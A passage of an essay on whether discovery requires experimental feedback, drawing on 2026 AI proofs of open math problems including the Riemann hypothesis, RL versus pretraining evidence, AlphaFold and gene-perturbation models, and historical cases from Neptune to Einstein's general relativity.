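On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's results on 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

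*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted, and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean for 42% of the 372. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, so the model did not catch all its own mistakes.

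Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Trying many candidates, much as FunSearch did, can sometimes produce a counterexample, but a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases. Most of the release therefore can't be explained as a large search for counterexamples.

Some of the proofs made the kind of connection that Patel had asked about in 2023. The mathematician Roman Sauer found his favourite trick in the solutions to two of the problems, which he said "could not be farther apart" (*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. It was already in print, in his paper with Sabine Braun and in a later one by Hannah Alpert. Using it in the new proofs required seeing where else it would work, but no new measurements.

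Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* observed in July 2026 that even the best AI contributions to mathematics had applied known techniques, and that developing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant further step. Sauer's example, from October, still fits that description. The distinction is less clear than it sounds, however, because human mathematicians also make most of their progress by applying known techniques to new problems.

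*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so OpenAI's release was not unusual in consisting mostly of general proofs.

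### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these results, which came about differently, concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The conjecture is that all the zeros of a certain kind have real part exactly ½. One of OpenAI's October papers had proved that none of these has a real part above ⅞, which was already far beyond anything previously known. That paper was an exception to the company's standard procedure, and probably took much more than three hours of computation.

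On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. According to *No. 035*, a newsletter on AI and science (Torres, 2026), the work took months of repeated guidance from an expert, whereas OpenAI used single prompts. Alpöge chose the approach by analogy with a simpler setting, where he and Claude had already found some of the main ideas. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

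Silver and Sutton warn that an expert who judges ideas in advance will hold a system back. Here the expert's judgement seems to have helped. This is one case, and nobody knows whether a single prompt would also have succeeded, but it suggests that prejudgement does little harm when a reliable test follows. Alpöge could favour an approach because it looked promising, and Lean would still reject it if it failed.

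The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and had no human-readable version. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, written independently of Lean's own, also accepted the proof. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and it also passed.

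Mathematicians thus knew that the hypothesis was true before they understood why. Most of them consider much of the work undone until they understand the reason. Still, the result shows how much a discoverer can rely on a verifier, since no expert had to find the argument plausible or even follow it.

### What feedback the models had

How much these successes count against the claim about imitation training depends on what feedback the models had, and the evidence about that feedback is uneven.

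| System | Feedback during training | Feedback at run time |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | None on the target problem | A score for every program |
| AlphaEvolve | None on the target problem | Scores and other test results |
| OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model | Reinforcement learning | No outside tools |
| OpenAI's October 2026 model | Not described in the announcement | Not described in the announcement |
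| Claude, for the Riemann hypothesis | Not disclosed for the internal models used | An expert's guidance, and Lean |

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) confirms the entry for AlphaEvolve, which makes all its discoveries at run time. Its Gemini models may well have been trained earlier with reinforcement learning on other problems.

We have to infer how the models in the two most recent cases were trained. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for its olympiad model and for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic used it on coding tasks for its released Claude models. It would be very surprising if either company had left it out of a stronger model. But neither has said which mathematical problems it trained its model on, how many there were, or whether it used Lean or some other judge to mark the answers.

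We also don't fully know what the models did at run time. An agent given a single prompt can still try and abandon many approaches in three hours. It might run code to test small cases, or do all its checking in its written reasoning. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. It also says it will add more Lean proofs as it obtains them, which suggests that people or models produced at least some of these after the original proofs. There is less doubt about Claude, since nobody could realistically write 17 million lines of valid Lean without running the checker along the way.

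OpenAI said it produced its earlier *first proof submissions* with "limited human supervision". That is fair, but it leaves out that the model received feedback. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy. They also passed its proofs back and forth with ChatGPT for checking, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts.

### Does training on checkable problems add new abilities?

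If reinforcement learning was essential to the 2026 results, it might have taught the models new ways to reason, or it might only have made them more reliable at things they could already do. The second possibility would support the view that text is enough much more strongly, because the abilities would have come from pretraining on text.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

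pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The comparison can reverse as k grows. For example, a model might solve problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2% before reinforcement learning, but afterwards solve A in 90% of attempts and never solve B.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
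| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good when each model gets one attempt. With 100 attempts, the original model does much better, because it almost always solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B. Training can easily cause such a loss. If the model makes 16 attempts at B during training, there is a 72% chance that all of them fail. Training then does not reinforce the approach that would have worked, while the model's successes on A make other approaches more common.

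Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model did about 9% better at 128 attempts without the extra training. The researchers concluded that the training they studied had not produced fundamentally new reasoning. They also found that a model could gain new abilities by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, which is nearly the opposite of what Sutton's argument would predict. This doesn't show that imitation is enough from the start, because the stronger model must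 have got its abilities from somewhere.

One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Every answer in the American AIME competition, a common test, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guesses at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being right at least once. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was right and a second model judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on AIME problems even with many attempts. But guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, because they read some of the original models' reasoning and found valid solutions.

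Other researchers argued that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. It then solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weakest, and much smaller on mathematics it already did well.

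The cleanest evidence comes from an artificial task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to combine operations it had never seen together, and could handle longer chains than those in training. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. Combining known steps in new ways is a large part of mathematics, so this result is more relevant to discovery than another competition score.

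The dispute is also partly about words. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so the original model would eventually produce any proof if given enough attempts. The number of attempts is what matters. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the figure to 99%, it will succeed about once in seven attempts. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now complete a proof that was practically impossible for it before.

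The 2026 proofs, the latest evidence, favour this last view but don't settle the matter. They are far longer than the solutions to the problems Yue and colleagues studied, so small gains in reliability should matter much more. But OpenAI has not reported how its model would have done before reinforcement learning. At three hours an attempt, testing a pretrained model a billion times on a single open problem would be impractical.

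### Whether a proof checker counts as the world

Discovery in mathematics clearly doesn't need laboratory experiments. The results also show that language models can get beyond what people had already written. But they don't show that learning from text alone is sufficient, because the strongest models almost certainly practised on problems with checkable answers. Nor are they evidence for or against Sutton's claim about the empirical world, since he had excluded mathematics from it.

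Someone who believes discovery needs feedback can draw the opposite conclusion. They can argue that a proof checker is part of the world, and that the successes of 2026 confirm that feedback was what had been missing. This view has some merit, since Lean's output counts as feedback from the world by the definition used here. Lean can also accept an argument that every expert would have dismissed.

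But Lean's verdict depends only on the proof and the rules of logic, so a sufficiently careful reasoner could work it out unaided. The olympiad model did something like this when it wrote correct proofs with no checker available. Lean corrects mistakes in reasoning, but unlike a thermometer, it doesn't supply facts about nature that logic alone can't establish. People who cite the 2026 proofs for either side often treat these two kinds of feedback as the same.

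Mathematicians also do experiments. Gauss studied tables of primes by hand, which led to the prime number theorem, and *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* describes how later mathematicians used computers in the same way. An agent that can run code can do this too. But in mathematics such evidence ranks below proof. Gauss's later estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is too high in every table computed so far, but in 1914 John Littlewood proved that it is too low for some numbers far beyond the tables. In physics, experimental evidence ranks above proof. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity are both consistent, and only measurements could decide between them.

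Mathematics is also unusually well recorded. A published proof is meant to contain everything a reader needs, so a model trained on the literature is missing relatively little. Mathematicians seldom publish failed attempts, but they can repeat one at a desk, whereas a chemist needs materials to repeat a failed reaction.

The weak point of a formal check is the statement being checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose work Torres summarises, showed that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof, so Lean did not verify the argument that people were reading. Someone has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. This is easy for a well-known problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's mathematical library already contains an agreed version.

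The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, how quickly and clearly an idea can be tested matters more than whether it concerns mathematics or the physical world. Ideas in medicine are mostly slow to test, since a trial of a drug to prevent dementia can take years and may still leave doctors unsure whether the drug works.

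## Protein structure: learning from measurements others had made

DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins without running any experiments. It trained on a fixed dataset, as a language model does in pretraining, and it receives no feedback from the world while it works. This makes it an apparent counterexample to the claim that discovery needs feedback. But AlphaFold's dataset differed from ordinary text because its core was measurements of protein shapes, which were what AlphaFold had to predict.

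A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, fairly easily, and they know billions of sequences. Measuring a shape is much harder. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that it takes months to years for each protein. At the time, experimenters had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins. Predicting the shape from the sequence alone had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

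### Fifty years of measurements

AlphaFold's ground-truth data, the measured structures used as correct answers in training, came from the Protein Data Bank. This public archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 200,000 by 2022, according to a review titled *Protein Data Bank*. *The role of structural bioinformatics resources* reports that scientists added 9,250 structures in 2011, more than in the archive's first 25 years. If measuring each of the 100,000 different proteins took one person only six months, the total would be 50,000 years of work.

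*The data universe of structural biology* describes how some of the archive's founders already saw in the 1960s that shared structures could help predict how proteins fold. For years, though, researchers did not have to deposit their structures. Most experimenters presumably measured a protein to learn about that protein. AlphaFold depended on their results being public and in a common format.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

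AlphaFold 2, the version that Jumper and colleagues describe, starts by searching databases for related sequences, usually versions of the same protein in other species. These give clues about which parts of the chain touch. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 sits against a negatively charged one at position 80. If a mutation reverses the charge at position 12, the protein may stop working unless position 80 changes too. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. In a sense, the related sequences are the results of natural experiments, because they are the ones that survived evolution.

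The network then works on two tables. One lists the related sequences, and the other holds what the network has worked out about each pair of positions in the chain. In 48 successive blocks, which Jumper and colleagues call the Evoformer, the network uses each table to update the other. The pair table also has to be geometrically consistent. If position A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 5 from C, then A can't be more than 10 from C. The network updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle the pair belongs to, so it can easily learn such constraints without being given them outright.

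Next, the structure module turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them in several rounds. It can temporarily break the chain to correct one part without moving the rest. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input. For one difficult protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the structure through most of its layers before reaching a good one. AlphaFold can therefore revise a predicted structure at run time, but only by further calculation.

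Training reduces the difference between the predicted and measured structures. The main measure of error is, in simplified form,

average over all k and i of min(c, ‖xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾‖)

Here xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the predicted position of atom i as seen from amino acid k, and yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its measured position from the same viewpoint. The constant c caps the penalty for any one atom. Because positions are compared from every amino acid's viewpoint, the error can distinguish a protein from its mirror image. An error based only on distances between atoms couldn't, because those distances are exactly the same in both, just as they are in a left and a right hand.

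AlphaFold also predicts its own accuracy at each position, on a scale from 0 to 100. It learns to do this by comparing its predictions with measured structures. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the real accuracy.

The team also used this score to create more training data. A first version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences that had no measured structure. The researchers kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from them and the rest from the Protein Data Bank. This improved accuracy considerably. As in AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the system learned from its own output. But the rules of Go determined who won each game, whereas the only check on AlphaFold's predictions was a confidence score that it had learned from measurements.

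### The blind test, and what AlphaFold discovered

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have recently measured but not yet released. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, excluding the worst 5% of each chain, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold typically placed the backbone to within the width of an atom. It also did well on thousands of structures released after its training data ended, including proteins with no close relative in the training set.

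These were real discoveries of a limited kind. AlphaFold correctly predicted facts that no text or dataset available to it contained, and other researchers could use them. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites studies that searched for molecules binding to a protein, some starting from AlphaFold 2's predictions and others from measured structures. The two approaches found similar numbers of new molecules, of similar quality. This is strong evidence that a system can infer many unmeasured facts from measured ones.

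AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins but did not produce a theory of how they fold. Jumper and colleagues write that it outputs the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which is slightly different from predicting what the chain would do by itself. For example, some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin. AlphaFold can predict their folded shape even when the haem is not in its input. This is odd as physics, since the chain alone wouldn't take that shape, but it is correct for a model trained to predict the structures in the data bank.

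Its accuracy falls substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available. This is another sign that it relies more on evolutionary evidence than on physics, since the forces on a protein chain don't depend on how many related sequences biologists have found.

AlphaFold's developers did get feedback from the world. An earlier version competed in CASP13, and the team replaced it with a completely different design before CASP14. So the claim about feedback may be true of the whole project, even though it is false of the trained network.

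### What happens when someone changes the protein

AlphaFold 3 and several similar systems predict how a protein fits together with other molecules, such as drugs. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of these systems by making changes that should ruin the fit. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all eleven amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, and separately simulated the physics to estimate how often the ATP would stay bound.

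| Change to the binding site | What the four models predicted | Time bound in the physics simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | ATP in roughly the right place | 61% |
| All eleven become glycine, the smallest amino acid | Nearly the same position | 42% |
| All eleven become phenylalanine, which is bulky | Two models left ATP fully inside the site, and the others still favoured it | 0% |
| Each becomes an amino acid with very different properties | ATP still in the site | 0% |

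The glycine test is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the ATP often stayed in place in the simulation too. The other two changes leave little doubt. Some of the predicted structures even had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 alone on 285 other complexes, making the same three kinds of change. In the complexes it had originally predicted correctly, it gave the same position more than half the time after each change.

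They suggest that this happens because changing eleven amino acids barely affects the search for related sequences, so the network receives almost the same evidence as before. The model has learned from its training data to associate proteins from this family with ATP in this pocket. This is the same problem as with the two switches in the first section, where observation alone couldn't predict the effect of setting one by hand. The archive probably makes it worse. When a molecule fails to bind, there is no complex to measure, so the archive has many examples of binding and few in which a change has destroyed it.

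The models weren't completely insensitive. As the researchers added methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which stops it from forming the bonds that hold it in place, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its pocket. But a more recent test, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found the same insensitivity in predictions of the protein's own shape.

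Many proteins also work by switching between shapes. According to the review *Targeting the Undruggable*, AlphaFold 2 mostly predicts just one of them. This is again partly because of the data, since a measured structure usually shows a protein in only one state.

### Planets without Newton

It is harder to test whether a network has learned the underlying law with proteins than with planetary orbits, because nobody has a simple law of folding to compare it with. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen.

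The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a star and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They gave the network some examples of the correct force and trained it to predict the rest. This should have been easy if the network had worked out Newton's law to predict orbits, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same formula search then recovered Newton's law all five times.

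They also gave three language models from 2025 the positions in five solar systems and a few of the forces, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor, although these models had certainly read about Newton's law. The prompt didn't say the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise this. The test was small, and current models are much stronger.

A lack of information in the orbits can't fully explain the network's failure. The main simulation did give the network hardly any way to learn m₂, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit and the planets didn't pull on each other. But when the researchers looked for a formula, they had supplied two correct forces from every test orbit, which is enough to work out the effect of the masses. The network also failed when they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses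 affect the motion.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, nothing in the network marked neighbouring bins as close together, and it never fully learned that they were. Without an accurate measure of distance, a network can't learn a law that depends on it. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up.

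Their network learned different things depending on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, it encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. This resembles the work of Johannes Kepler, who described the orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. With only the last two, the network encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Both versions learned passively from the same kind of data, so the network didn't need to interact with the planets to represent the force.

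However, Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. Their simulation was also easier, since every planet orbited a star of the same mass. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its star pulls on it, so this version would fail if the stars' masses differed, as they did in the original study.

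The version that saw 100 positions also made better predictions. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked Kepler's description over Newton's. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily change that, because the training rewards predicting orbits, and an ellipse is very good for that. Newton's law is valuable because it also covers falling apples and tides. For training to favour Newton's law, it would have to include problems that ellipses don't help with.

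Vafa told MIT that the study tests whether models have moved from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they can (MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*). That scope is right, because another group had already recovered the law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

### Predicting what a gene change does to a cell

In cell biology, the most important measurements require intervening in the cell. Researchers turn a gene up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Several groups have trained large models on data from millions of cells, most of them unaltered, hoping to predict such results without doing the experiment.

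Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with some deliberately crude methods. In one test, the models learned from experiments that turned up 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then had to predict the results for 62 other pairs. The crude method simply added the two separate effects:

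prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result with no change

If a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is normally 5, rises to 6 when A goes up and to 5.5 when B goes up, adding the two effects predicts 6.5 when both go up. All seven models had larger errors than this method. Adding effects can never predict a surprising interaction between two genes, which is what biologists would most like to find. But none of the models spotted interactions better than a method that assumed nothing ever changes.

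Predicting the effect of altering a gene that was not altered in the training data was no easier. The models couldn't consistently beat a simple linear model or the average of all the effects in the training data. The best method was the linear model with an added description of each gene, based on what happened when researchers altered that gene in a different type of cell. Descriptions learned from huge collections of mostly unaltered cells helped only a little. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but its results are what one would expect if predicting interventions requires data on interventions.

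The main reply is that the scoring was unfair. Most genes barely respond to any given change, so a method that always predicts the average gets most of them nearly right and scores well, even though its predictions give a biologist no information about the gene in question. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 measures on 14 datasets to see which could distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones. On the measures that could, deep learning beat the average and the linear model, and sometimes beat adding the effects too.

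This reply is partly right, but newer results are still mixed. In the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, which drew more than 1,200 teams, models did not consistently beat naive methods on every measure, and the winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics (Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*). In November 2026, *OCCAM* (2026) reported a new deep model that came first in 5 of 12 comparisons that included simple methods. *PerturbDiff* (2026) describes another model that ranked first on two large datasets and second on a smaller one, which fits the idea that these models need more intervention data. All nine models in *VCBench* (2026) also did better on pairs of genes when the training data covered more of the genes involved.

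### Interaction or the right measurements

AlphaFold shows that a learner can discover facts about the world without interacting with it. It needed only the results of experiments that other people had done over half a century. The gene studies also support this, since the linear model that did best learned from measurements of cells that other people had altered. In both fields, having the right kind of measurement mattered more than who made it.

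This answers part of Sutton's criticism of imitation. Like pretraining, AlphaFold's training adjusts a network to reproduce recorded answers. But these answers are positions of atoms, so a popular mistake about a protein affects them much less than it would affect a collection of papers. A language model is at a disadvantage because papers mostly describe structures in words and pictures, while the coordinates are in the archive.

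Even the right measurements are not always enough. The simulated orbits were perfectly accurate, but the first network still didn't learn the law behind them. Existing gene data may also contain more information than today's models can use. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a method that predicted the effect of a new gene change from similar past experiments reached a correlation of 0.21 with the true effect. When the researchers let it use the true result to choose the most similar past experiments, the correlation rose to 0.59. A real method wouldn't have the true result, so it shouldn't be expected to reach 0.59, but the increase suggests that the data already contained useful evidence that the models failed to find.

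The best argument for interaction is that some fields have far too many possible experiments for any archive to cover. The pairs experiment measured 19,264 genes, which could form about 186 million pairs. It tested 124 of those pairs in one type of cell, and the results may differ in another. Some cells that matter in disease are also difficult or impossible to alter in a laboratory, so the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge required predictions for cell types in which the models had no data on altered cells (Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026)). Proteins were an easier problem because evolution had produced many variants of most of them.

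Researchers can't measure everything, so someone has to choose what to measure next. A system that learns from an archive is limited to measurements that other people chose for their own reasons, but one that can order experiments, as some laboratory agents now do, can select those that would resolve its greatest uncertainty. For the gene pairs, that could mean testing a few hundred well-chosen combinations instead of waiting decades for an archive comparable to the Protein Data Bank.

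## Discoveries made by reasoning over existing evidence

AlphaFold relied on measurements that other people had made. Scientists have sometimes also reached new conclusions from published evidence, by reasoning alone. These are the best historical cases against the claim that discovery needs feedback. For each one, it matters what was already known, what the reasoning added, and how scientists confirmed the conclusion.

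### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was drifting away from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Either the law was slightly wrong or an unseen body was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England both assumed an unseen planet and worked backwards from its pull on Uranus to calculate its mass and orbit. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin searched where Le Verrier had suggested and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the predicted position.

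The discovery involved some luck. Le Verrier had put his planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but Neptune is only 30 times as far. In the 1840s, the predicted and actual positions happened to lie in nearly the same direction, so Galle found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had told him to look.

In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same method on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun. After he allowed for the pull of the other planets, 38 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) of this movement per century remained unexplained. Later work raised the figure to about 43. Le Verrier proposed one or more small bodies inside Mercury's orbit, and a country doctor soon reported seeing one cross the Sun. Astronomers looked for this planet, Vulcan, for about fifty years, but it doesn't exist.

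Le Verrier's reasoning was about as good when he predicted Vulcan as when he predicted Neptune. He used the same law, mathematics and kind of data both times, and it took telescope observations to show that he was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan.

In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing the law of gravity so that the force weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the power is 2 + δ, the perihelion advances by about πδ radians per orbit, so Mercury's 415 orbits a century give 43 arcseconds. Better calculations of the Moon's motion ruled this out within about ten years. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger attributed the advance to dust near the Sun, an explanation many astronomers found acceptable.

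### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

A case from medicine is much closer to what Patel asked for. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which blood vessels in their fingers and toes tighten, usually in the cold. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that papers on Raynaud's described patients with unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped too readily and vessels that constricted too strongly. A separate set of papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less prone to constrict. The two sets of papers didn't cite each other. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge".

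He made this inference without an experiment, but it could easily have been wrong. Thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks, in which case thinning it would not prevent them. The papers on Raynaud's mostly reported correlations, so this is the same problem as with the two switches. Fish oil's effects on blood would also link it to many other conditions, and it presumably doesn't help with all of them.

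In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. If fish oil had no effect, a difference at least this favourable to it would arise by chance about one time in eight. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit. Swanson's hypothesis was a good one, but this trial fell well short of establishing fish oil as a treatment.

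### How Einstein reached general relativity

General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, is a harder case for the view that discovery needs experiments. The philosopher of science John Norton (2020) argues in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that many other discoveries in physics began with new experimental results in which the theory was already implicit. Einstein had much less evidence to work from. Norton thinks Einstein's most significant empirical guide was a fact known since the seventeenth century, that all bodies fall with the same acceleration.

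This fact is odder than it looks, because mass plays two roles in Newton's theory. Inertial mass, mᵢ, measures how hard it is to accelerate a body, and gravitational mass, m₉, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body's acceleration, in a field of strength g, is

a = (m₉ / mᵢ) · g

All bodies fall at the same rate only if each body's gravitational mass equals its inertial mass. Experiments had confirmed that the two were equal, eventually to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain why.

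The second clue was a conflict between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. In Newton's theory, the Sun's pull on the Earth depends on where the Sun is at that same moment, but special relativity had shown that observers moving differently disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. Norton's *Einstein for Everyone* explains that this seemed easy to fix. If gravity travelled at the speed of light, a change in the Sun would affect its pull on the Earth about eight minutes later. Several theories of this kind were possible, and leading thinkers such as Henri Poincaré saw no serious difficulty.

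In 1907, Einstein found a problem with theories that modified Newton's gravity to fit special relativity. In these theories, a body moving sideways falls more slowly than one dropped from rest. In the simplest version, the fractional difference is about v²/c², where v is the sideways speed and c is the speed of light. For a bullet travelling at a kilometre a second, that is one part in 90 billion, far too small for anyone to measure. Other physicists ignored the difference, but Einstein assumed that the old rule that all bodies fall at the same rate was exactly true, and he rejected the theories.

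He then looked for a theory of gravity in which the rule had to hold. A physicist in a closed box that is pulled through empty space with steady acceleration would see all the objects she released fall to the floor at the same rate, because the floor would be accelerating towards them. Einstein's principle of equivalence proposed that her situation is physically the same as being in a uniform gravitational field, for light and clocks as well as for falling objects. She would see a ray of light crossing the box curve towards the floor, so gravity must also bend light.

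Einstein took eight years to get from this principle to a complete theory, and he spent more than two of them on a mistake. By 1912 he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which he learned from his friend Marcel Grossmann. In 1913 the two came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they did not seem to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak. They seemed to disagree because Einstein wrongly believed that space around the Sun must be flat. He and Grossmann published different equations, now called the *Entwurf* (draft) theory.

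Norton argues that Einstein's principles could not have led him to general relativity by themselves. In 1912 the principle of equivalence led him to a theory that violated conservation of momentum, so he weakened the principle. He also insisted that any new theory conserve energy and agree with Newton's wherever Newton's worked. These requirements sum up a vast number of past measurements. Einstein ran no experiments, but earlier ones ruled out most of the theories he might otherwise have adopted.

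### Mercury and the eclipse

In December 1907, Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped a relativistic theory of gravity would explain the motion of Mercury's perihelion (Einstein, 1907). In June 1913, he and another friend, Michele Besso, calculated how much of that motion his draft theory could account for. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* describes their surviving notes (Janssen and Renn, 2021). Their first result was 1,821 arcseconds a century, and Einstein wrote beside it that he had checked it independently. But they had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, the result was 100 times too large. The draft theory actually gave 18 arcseconds, less than half of the unexplained motion.

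Einstein kept the theory and said nothing about the 18 arcseconds. Janssen and Renn think this was rational because the shortfall was disappointing but didn't refute the theory. Two years later, Einstein listed the shortfall among his reasons for giving up the theory.

In the theory he completed in November 1915, a planet's perihelion advances in each orbit by

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) radians

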